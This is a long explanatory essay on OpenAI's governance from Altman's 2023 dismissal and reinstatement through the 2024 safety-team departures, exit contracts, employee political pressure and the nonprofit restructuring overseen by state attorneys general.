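On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day. They wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its ability to do its job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Brockman was the board's chair but had known nothing of the plan, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

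Altman's supporters organised quickly. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that letting this happen would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission.

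That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and thought Toner was the director who most supported the merger. He was very unhappy about the idea. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

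By Sunday Murati, the directors' choice as interim chief executive, had moved to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. They put out a second statement saying that Altman's lack of transparency had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she would not put her name to it.

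Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about half past two he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors were convinced he had to go and did not care if everyone quit. She hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

Nadella had a strong interest in doing so. He testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors, and called their handling "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He worried that OpenAI's staff would leave in large numbers, and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk or starting a new company. On Monday he announced that the two would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and he offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

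Within days, more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening a mass move to Microsoft. Murati's name was first. Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped to announce Altman's dismissal. One of the signatories' complaints was that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive.

On Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Eight days later, in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

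### Altman's answers under oath

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, after the jury had heard from the people who dismissed him. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes, according to Quartz (2026). Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all accused him under oath of lying, misleading or deceiving them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

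Altman said the directors had misunderstood him and that he felt bad about it. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that came without warning and with very little explanation. He said he went back because he cared about the mission and the people at OpenAI.

Altman's answer fits some of the evidence, since a busy chief executive can forget to brief a part-time board, and two executives can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what he promised them. It is less convincing as a reply to Murati, who described a specific statement about what the company's lawyers had said. The jury did not have to decide who was wrong about that statement.

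Molo also used the episode to question whether OpenAI's directors could really dismiss anyone. He produced messages that Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, exchanged on the weekend after the firing. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Molo pressed Altman about his terms for returning, which included replacing the old board with one that Nadella had approved. If that is accurate, the main investor had a say in who would supervise the chief executive, although the nonprofit structure had deliberately given investors no vote.

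### The outside review

As part of the settlement, OpenAI commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but did not release the full report.

The summary partly supported both sides. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

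This last finding is narrower than it may appear, because the directors needed to show only that dismissing Altman was a reasonable choice, not that they were obliged to do it. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive who has broken no rule, and WilmerHale agreed that trust had broken down. Taylor, by then the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

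The firm also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Many people had assumed otherwise, partly because Toner and McCauley came from a community worried about AI. The trial testimony mostly supports WilmerHale's finding, since the witnesses talked far more about honesty and management than about any dangerous model. But honesty and safety are hard to separate here. The directors relied on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was following its own safety procedures, and at least one of the alleged lies was about such a procedure. So even if they did not think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, they could have worried about how they would find out if a later model was.

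There is reason to treat the review with some caution, because the two people who oversaw it, Taylor and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that reinstated Altman. Altman had also publicly thanked both of them for what they did during the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but they would have found it very awkward to conclude that OpenAI should not have taken Altman back. Toner and McCauley responded to the findings with a joint statement, which appears in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

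### Why the directors lost

One common explanation is that the directors communicated badly, and they did. They accused a famous executive of dishonesty and then refused to give an example, so employees and investors had to guess, and Altman's friends readily described the dismissal as a coup. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati, because publishing the screenshots would have revealed their source. Still, they could have prepared a fuller account for Nadella and the senior staff.

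But a better explanation would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and Sutskever had written it up, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

The memo's weakness cannot explain much of the revolt, because hardly any of the 750 or so signatories had seen it. A flawless memo, kept equally secret, would have done no better. In writing it, Sutskever relied heavily on one colleague, checked very little and mixed serious accusations with office politics. On that evidence, the directors had good grounds to investigate Altman but weaker grounds to dismiss him the same week. Murati later repeated one of the central accusations under oath, which makes the directors' case look stronger than it did at the time.

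Money must have mattered more. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so anyone who expected to become rich from it had an obvious reason to want Altman back. Sutskever denied that his own shares, reportedly worth about $4 billion, affected his thinking. Nobody can say how many others would have signed without the sale, since loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues and fear for the company were also reasons to sign. But the money alone doesn't explain why staff saw Altman's return as the only way to save the deal. The directors might have calmed them with a respected new leader and a promise from the buyers to go ahead, but they had arranged neither.

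The directors' most damaging mistake was their lack of allies, and Murati was the ally they most needed. She knew the company, had the staff's respect, and had complained about Altman for more than a year. The directors seem to have assumed that she would defend their decision. But she may have wanted Altman to behave better without wanting him to leave, and she apparently told the directors that she would stay on as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" what they had done. Toner thought Murati failed to see that only she could do that. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. The criticism is fair, but the directors should have found out what Murati would say in public before they gave her the job.

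Their ties to the rest of the staff were even weaker. When Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, he expected to visit OpenAI about once a week. Sutskever said he saw McCauley there about as often as the board met. He also said that Toner lived in Washington at least some of the time and did not attend every meeting in person. Sutskever worked with the staff every day, but he badly misjudged their reaction. According to the deposition transcript, he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

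The directors also had a reason to keep their plan secret. If they had sounded out Nadella or a dozen managers, somebody would have told Altman, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then stop them. But secrecy made it hard to build support. Anyone trying to remove a well-connected leader faces this problem, because the people whose support is most useful are often that leader's friends.

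Altman's friends were unusually useful. Besides Nadella, Taylor and Summers, he thanked Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Will Hurd, an OpenAI director until a few months earlier, for putting their lives on hold to help. People worried about AI had spent years trying to build personal relationships like these with lab leaders, but Altman had built more of them, with people who controlled more money and jobs.

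Nadella's offer was especially important because Microsoft promised to hire everyone, so employees could threaten to resign without the usual worry about who would be left without a job. Alex Turner later worried that Google could break up a group of protesters by paying some of them to stay. Many OpenAI employees reportedly did not want to work at Microsoft and hoped the threat alone would succeed. The directors could not be sure these employees would stay, and losing even a third of the staff would have put OpenAI in serious trouble.

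Legally, the directors could have ignored the letter and kept control of the charity. With Altman and Brockman off the board, only four members remained, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. But they might soon have been supervising an almost empty company while Altman and his staff built the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have authority over them.

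Toner's remark about the mission had the same problem. OpenAI's charter puts humanity's interests ahead of the company's, so closing OpenAI could be right in some circumstances, and Sutskever himself said he could imagine extreme ones. But closing it makes AI safer only if the work stops or moves somewhere more careful. Nadella was ready to hire the whole staff, so most of the work would have continued at Microsoft. The directors' threat to let OpenAI fail was therefore weak, even if they meant it.

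The connections that had helped to put Toner on the board also made it harder for her to win sympathy, because they gave her opponents an easy way to question her motives. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer traced these connections step by step, from Open Philanthropy through Karnofsky to the Amodeis and Anthropic. The evidence that the dismissal was an attempt by one group of friends to hand OpenAI to another is poor. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and strongly opposed the merger, and D'Angelo did not belong to the group. But Toner's connections, together with her paper and the merger talks, could make the dismissal look that way.

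### The board afterwards

The directors did use their votes to win concessions that they could not have won if they had only been advisers. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not at first to the board, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct.

| Date | Voting directors |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
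| 17 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| 8 March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor |

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. After WilmerHale finished its review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. The three other new members were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on OpenAI's mission and strategy.

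The new directors had much more experience running large organisations than Toner and McCauley, and would probably have handled a dismissal more competently. They had less background in the risks of advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, told the jury that this had worried her at the time. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, one of several prominent departures that year.

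The board still had the same legal power over the chief executive, but its membership had changed. D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman. In 2025 Simo gave up her board seat to become a senior executive at OpenAI, reporting to Altman.

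## The 2024 safety departures at OpenAI and the leverage of staff

In July 2023, four months before Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It pledged a large share of its computing power to the problem, an unusually concrete promise to its safety researchers. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Its members had worked alongside OpenAI's executives every day, but they had no vote and no contract guaranteeing them the computing power. They could resign and speak out, but OpenAI's exit paperwork made speaking out very expensive.

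### The 20% pledge

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever warned that AI far beyond human ability could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. OpenAI trained its chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method that fails once people can no longer judge a model's work. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, test it thoroughly, and then run it on an enormous scale to work out how to align far more capable AI. They gave themselves four years. OpenAI's pledge of computing power was essential to the plan, which needed far more of it than most safety research.

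The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI promised, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which excluded any chips it obtained later. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned how its share would be calculated. It might get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last.

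An invented example shows how much these readings differ. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, and its capacity then doubled annually to 200, 400 and 800 units, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each year | Share of first year's capacity | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 5.3% |
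| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, the figure is about a twentieth of the total. The real figure would be lower, because OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips.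 OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for products.

On the loosest reading, OpenAI could have provided 1% or 2% in the first year without breaking the promise, since the rest could have come by 2027. It closed the team after ten months, so nobody learned whether it would have provided the rest.

After the release of GPT-4, Leike had written privately to the directors that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first, and safety third. When he complained to Mira Murati about the missing computing power, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

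Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its share of chips. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and five of the sources said the shortages then got worse. If they are right, the team's resources depended heavily on Sutskever's relationship with Altman, and the team suffered when it collapsed. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would mean that even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get OpenAI to deliver what it had publicly promised.

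OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In July 2024 five US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, and Altman said much the same in public. The original announcement partly supports this account, because in it OpenAI promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described work on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT, as additional to this effort. If OpenAI now counted that work towards the 20%, it could meet the target without doing any more research on superintelligence alignment.

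### Who left, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He also told the New York Times that he had once urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend less effort on making models more capable. According to Kokotajlo, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. This is only one side of the conversation, but it suggests that Kokotajlo had access to OpenAI's leader and apparently persuaded him, with little effect.

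That same month OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and accused him of leaking information. He said the document in question was harmless. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. He did not criticise OpenAI and said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI. His statement is hard to reconcile with the memo he had written about Altman the previous autumn. He may have changed his mind or wanted to leave quietly, and he still owned OpenAI shares. The next month he started his own lab, Safe Superintelligence.

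Leike was much blunter. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on his team that it was reassigning them.

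Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May before hearing that Sutskever or Leike was leaving. She shared their concerns and added her own about how OpenAI made decisions, whether it enforced its policies, and its effects on inequality and the environment. She also warned about companies that divide the people trying to hold them to account. Fortune (2024) read this as suggesting that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams, though Krueger's post referred to technology companies in general. She evidently didn't want readers to treat present harms and future catastrophes as competing concerns.

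Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over trying to solve the problem in theory. Many safety researchers would agree that experiments on real models are valuable, and Leike's team had asked for chips to run them, so the reply did little to address his complaint.

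Staff who left later were less uniformly critical. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped to create ChatGPT, took over much of Leike's work and then left for Anthropic that August after almost nine years. Altman called him "a great friend to all of us", according to Fortune (2024). Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had backed such research. His account deserves weight because he had run the work himself. He was also leaving on friendly terms, and his experience came after the period that Leike described.

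Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for artificial general intelligence, left in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted more freedom to publish and thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it. OpenAI said it supported his decision and offered to help with his new research, but he was wary of accepting because it might compromise his independence.

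OpenAI then broke up his AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, a member, testified in 2026 that the company let people look for other jobs internally, but she could not find one doing the work she cared about. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her view that OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

The resignations had little visible effect on OpenAI's priorities. In November 2023 almost the whole staff had threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. In 2024 safety researchers left one or a few at a time, and most of them did not work on the next product, so OpenAI could release it without them. Their departures also removed some of the employees most likely to object.

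### The exit contracts

The researchers' criticisms received much more attention after Vox reported on 17 May that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. They could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign, broke the ban, or even acknowledged that it existed.

For many employees this equity was worth far more than their savings. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and it was later reported to be worth about $1.7 million. He had mentioned giving it up on the forum LessWrong, which helped draw attention to the contracts. Other former employees could not safely explain their silence, so outsiders might have wrongly concluded that they had no complaints.

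The day after Vox's report, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him. On 22 May Vox published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He had therefore approved powers that he later said should never have existed, but this does not prove that he was lying, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

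On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticise them.

Private objections had achieved much less. Vox found that OpenAI gave some departing employees only seven days to sign long, complicated agreements and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When one employee hesitated, the company warned that refusing could affect their equity. After another declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI told him it could stop him from selling his equity, which would have made it almost worthless while the company remained private.

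Publicity worked quickly on the equity terms partly because OpenAI had little to lose by dropping them. If it really had never cancelled anyone's equity, it was giving up only a threat. The terms also affected every employee, including engineers with no particular worry about AI safety, and would have put off new recruits. Kahn's report that the Superalignment team had not received its pledged computing power appeared in the same week and also embarrassed OpenAI, but the company needed those chips for its products, and it did not restore the team or publish an account of the team's share of computing power. Public pressure, like private persuasion, seems to have worked much better on requests that required little sacrifice.

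The withdrawal still mattered a great deal, because former staff could now describe what they had seen. It also affected Anthropic. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had banned criticism, said this conflicted with the company's mission, and released the people who had signed them.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories, four of whom still worked there, stayed anonymous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it.

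The letter's main argument concerned a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover people who report illegal conduct, but in 2024 much of what worried these employees was legal. A lab could skip a safety test or ignore its own published policy without breaking any law, and an employee who revealed this might break a confidentiality agreement. The signatories asked every leading lab to accept four principles:

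1. It would not ban criticism of its handling of risks, or use people's equity to punish it.
2. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let current and former employees criticise it in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

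OpenAI had largely granted the first request for its own former staff two weeks earlier. The last request was much harder to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed and the lab would have to tolerate the disclosure. A company could reasonably fear that an employee would misjudge a risk or reveal something useful to a competitor. But if the lab refused, an employee whose managers had ignored a serious warning would have no protected way to take it further.

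OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. No leading lab publicly adopted all four principles. California came closer to meeting the second in 2025, when its law SB 53 required the largest AI developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and barred companies from retaliating against them. Staff now have a legal right to protections that the letter had asked companies to grant voluntarily, though the law covers a narrower group of people than the letter did.

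Neel Nanda, one of the two DeepMind signatories, later argued for being a trusted technical adviser inside a lab. He said he had no specific complaint about his current or former employers. He evidently did not think people had to choose between quiet influence and a protected right to speak publicly, and the experience of Leike's team suggests why somebody might want both.

### Should worried people work at the labs?

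The events of 2024 also embarrassed people who had encouraged others to join OpenAI. That year 80,000 Hours warned readers against joining a lab mainly to influence it. This was a substantial change, because influencing labs from inside had been an important reason to join them.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. He thought the exit contracts and the Superalignment pledge showed that OpenAI would manipulate its own staff, and that a new safety researcher would be in a weak position there. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but still wanted to list jobs that might directly reduce the danger. He said that a listing was not an endorsement. Ben Hoffman's objection to Open Philanthropy's grant also applies here, since newcomers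 may well treat a trusted organisation's listing as approval, whatever its staff intend.

Some critics argue more broadly that safety work at the labs does more harm than good. They say that safety researchers make a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and reassure politicians, and that safety research may also improve the lab's products. For instance, training chatbots on human ratings began as alignment research, pioneered by Leike and Paul Christiano, among others, and helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. A researcher could therefore do good alignment work and still speed up the AI race, while earning equity that gives them a reason to stay.

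Christiano defended this research in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found another way to make language models useful, and that studying how human feedback fails was a necessary step towards better methods. He is probably right that the delay would have been fairly short, because companies had a strong interest in fixing the problem. But a short delay could matter to someone who thinks the world has only a few years to prepare.

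Whether a careful researcher should take a safety job at a lab depends largely on who would otherwise do it. If the lab would hire someone equally capable who cares less about catastrophe, the public gains nothing when the careful researcher stays away. If the lab would struggle to fill the post, staying away might slow it down, but might also leave important tests undone. Safety jobs differ a lot in this respect, so a single verdict on all of them is hard to defend. The record at OpenAI is the critics' best evidence on the narrower question of influence. Sutskever and Leike were about as senior as safety researchers can be, and they could not secure the resources for their own team. A new recruit who hoped to redirect the company had little reason to expect to succeed, but might still do useful research and could become a credible witness if something went wrong.

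### Brockman's super PAC

By 2026 some of OpenAI's safety researchers were using other kinds of pressure. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which announced that they would give $50 million in all. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It supported candidates favourable to the AI industry and campaigned against several who wanted stricter rules.

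At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group represented OpenAI's views and that the company had never donated to a super PAC. Several employees were pleased, and one researcher said that staff could now show the statement to people working in Congress.

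Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed this account. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, and people in AI policy believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who ran the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that the "corporate funders all have a say".

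Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current involvement. Leamer may have used the company's name to mean its president's money, and no payment from OpenAI is publicly known, so the company's statement could be literally true. But it omitted Lehane's part in creating the group, which employees worried about the relationship would have wanted to know about.

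The staff may have won something more substantial on legislation. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from some liability. After employees said they were disappointed, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer noted that Build American AI later endorsed SB 315 too. The timing suggests that employees influenced OpenAI's decision, but the company was also facing public hostility to AI and had its own reasons to look more responsible.

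About ten days after the June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused them and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The super PAC had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so Brockman may already have had doubts before the meeting with Lehane.

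Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff. Public anger is the main alternative explanation. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reported that the super PAC had become so unpopular that about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse its money. But the workers wrote in September, three months after Brockman's message. Voters' hostility to AI was growing well before then and probably contributed. Still, Brockman explained his decision to his staff in terms of the super PAC's effect on them.

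Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported in July that seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of it. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

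Several of these donors gave their names and kept working at OpenAI, which would have been hard to imagine under the exit terms of early 2024. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as a sign that employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about her conclusion.

Brockman's retreat saved him $25 million that he would otherwise have given away. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. By the end of June it had raised about 100 times as much as Guardrails Alliance. It had also spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Groups that favoured stronger safeguards spent more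 than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost.

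## OpenAI's restructuring and the role of attorneys general and courts

OpenAI's employees could resign or embarrass its leaders in public, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could take the company to court. An attorney general is a state's chief law officer, who also supervises charities. The charity that controlled OpenAI's business was incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Neither attorney general depended on Sam Altman's goodwill, and OpenAI's leaders had to deal with both when they tried to end the charity's control.

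### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, hire its own staff, and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

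OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares, but OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit, and had warned them that its mission came before profit. OpenAI's lawyers gave a more urgent reason in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, writing that many investors had turned the company down because of its structure and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

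Under this plan the nonprofit would have been wealthy but with little power. Its directors had authority over the whole organisation, which is how four of them could dismiss Altman in 2023, but they would have kept only the rights of a minority shareholder. The nonprofit would also have lost its right to decide what to do with artificial general intelligence and its claim to profits above the caps, which would be worth most if AI became as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected. Fortune (2024) noted that under the existing licensing terms, investors would not have profited from artificial general intelligence at all.

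The attorneys general stood to lose power too, because normally only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit working on separate projects would make it easier for OpenAI to become a normal company.

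### Why OpenAI changed its mind

The attorneys general began investigating before OpenAI published anything about its restructuring plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity.

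Two campaigns pressed the attorneys general to act. In April 2025 Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. It has since grown to more than 60 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Some members remembered the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after their charitable wealth had gone to separately governed foundations, and they wanted the same independence for OpenAI's charitable assets.

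Former OpenAI employees, who knew what the company had promised its staff, ran the other campaign, Not For Private Gain, with lawyers and AI safety advocates. They asked both attorneys general to block the plan. Some former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, calling nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" that had helped OpenAI recruit.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman told staff that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office also credited its own "engagement and prompting", together with Bonta's. The attorneys general's influence is a convincing explanation because a lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring for years, and OpenAI needed to finish it soon to meet its investors' conditions and secure money it had already raised.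 Both sides also had a reason to give this explanation, since officials like to show results and OpenAI wanted to look cooperative.

Musk's part is harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told journalists the lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, though its writer clearly did not believe him. Musk had also tried to buy control of OpenAI that February. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was then considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. So Altman and his colleagues had their own reason to let the nonprofit keep the power to choose directors, since this would protect them from an unfriendly shareholder as well as protect the public.

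OpenAI also conceded less than it might seem, since it still got rid of the caps and gave investors ordinary shares. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said investors were happy to continue funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

There is very little evidence that private persuasion mattered. The attorneys general negotiated in private, but OpenAI knew they could sue. The nearest thing to trusted advisers was a temporary commission OpenAI appointed to guide its charitable work. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of one of the foundations created in the 1990s. They recommended a $50 million fund for community groups, more transparency, and a clearer separation between the charity's mission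 and the company's commercial interests. OpenAI created the fund, which equals about 0.04% of the stake the nonprofit later received. But it kept nearly the same people in charge of both the charity and the business. A friend or director may have changed Altman's mind in private, but nobody involved has said so.

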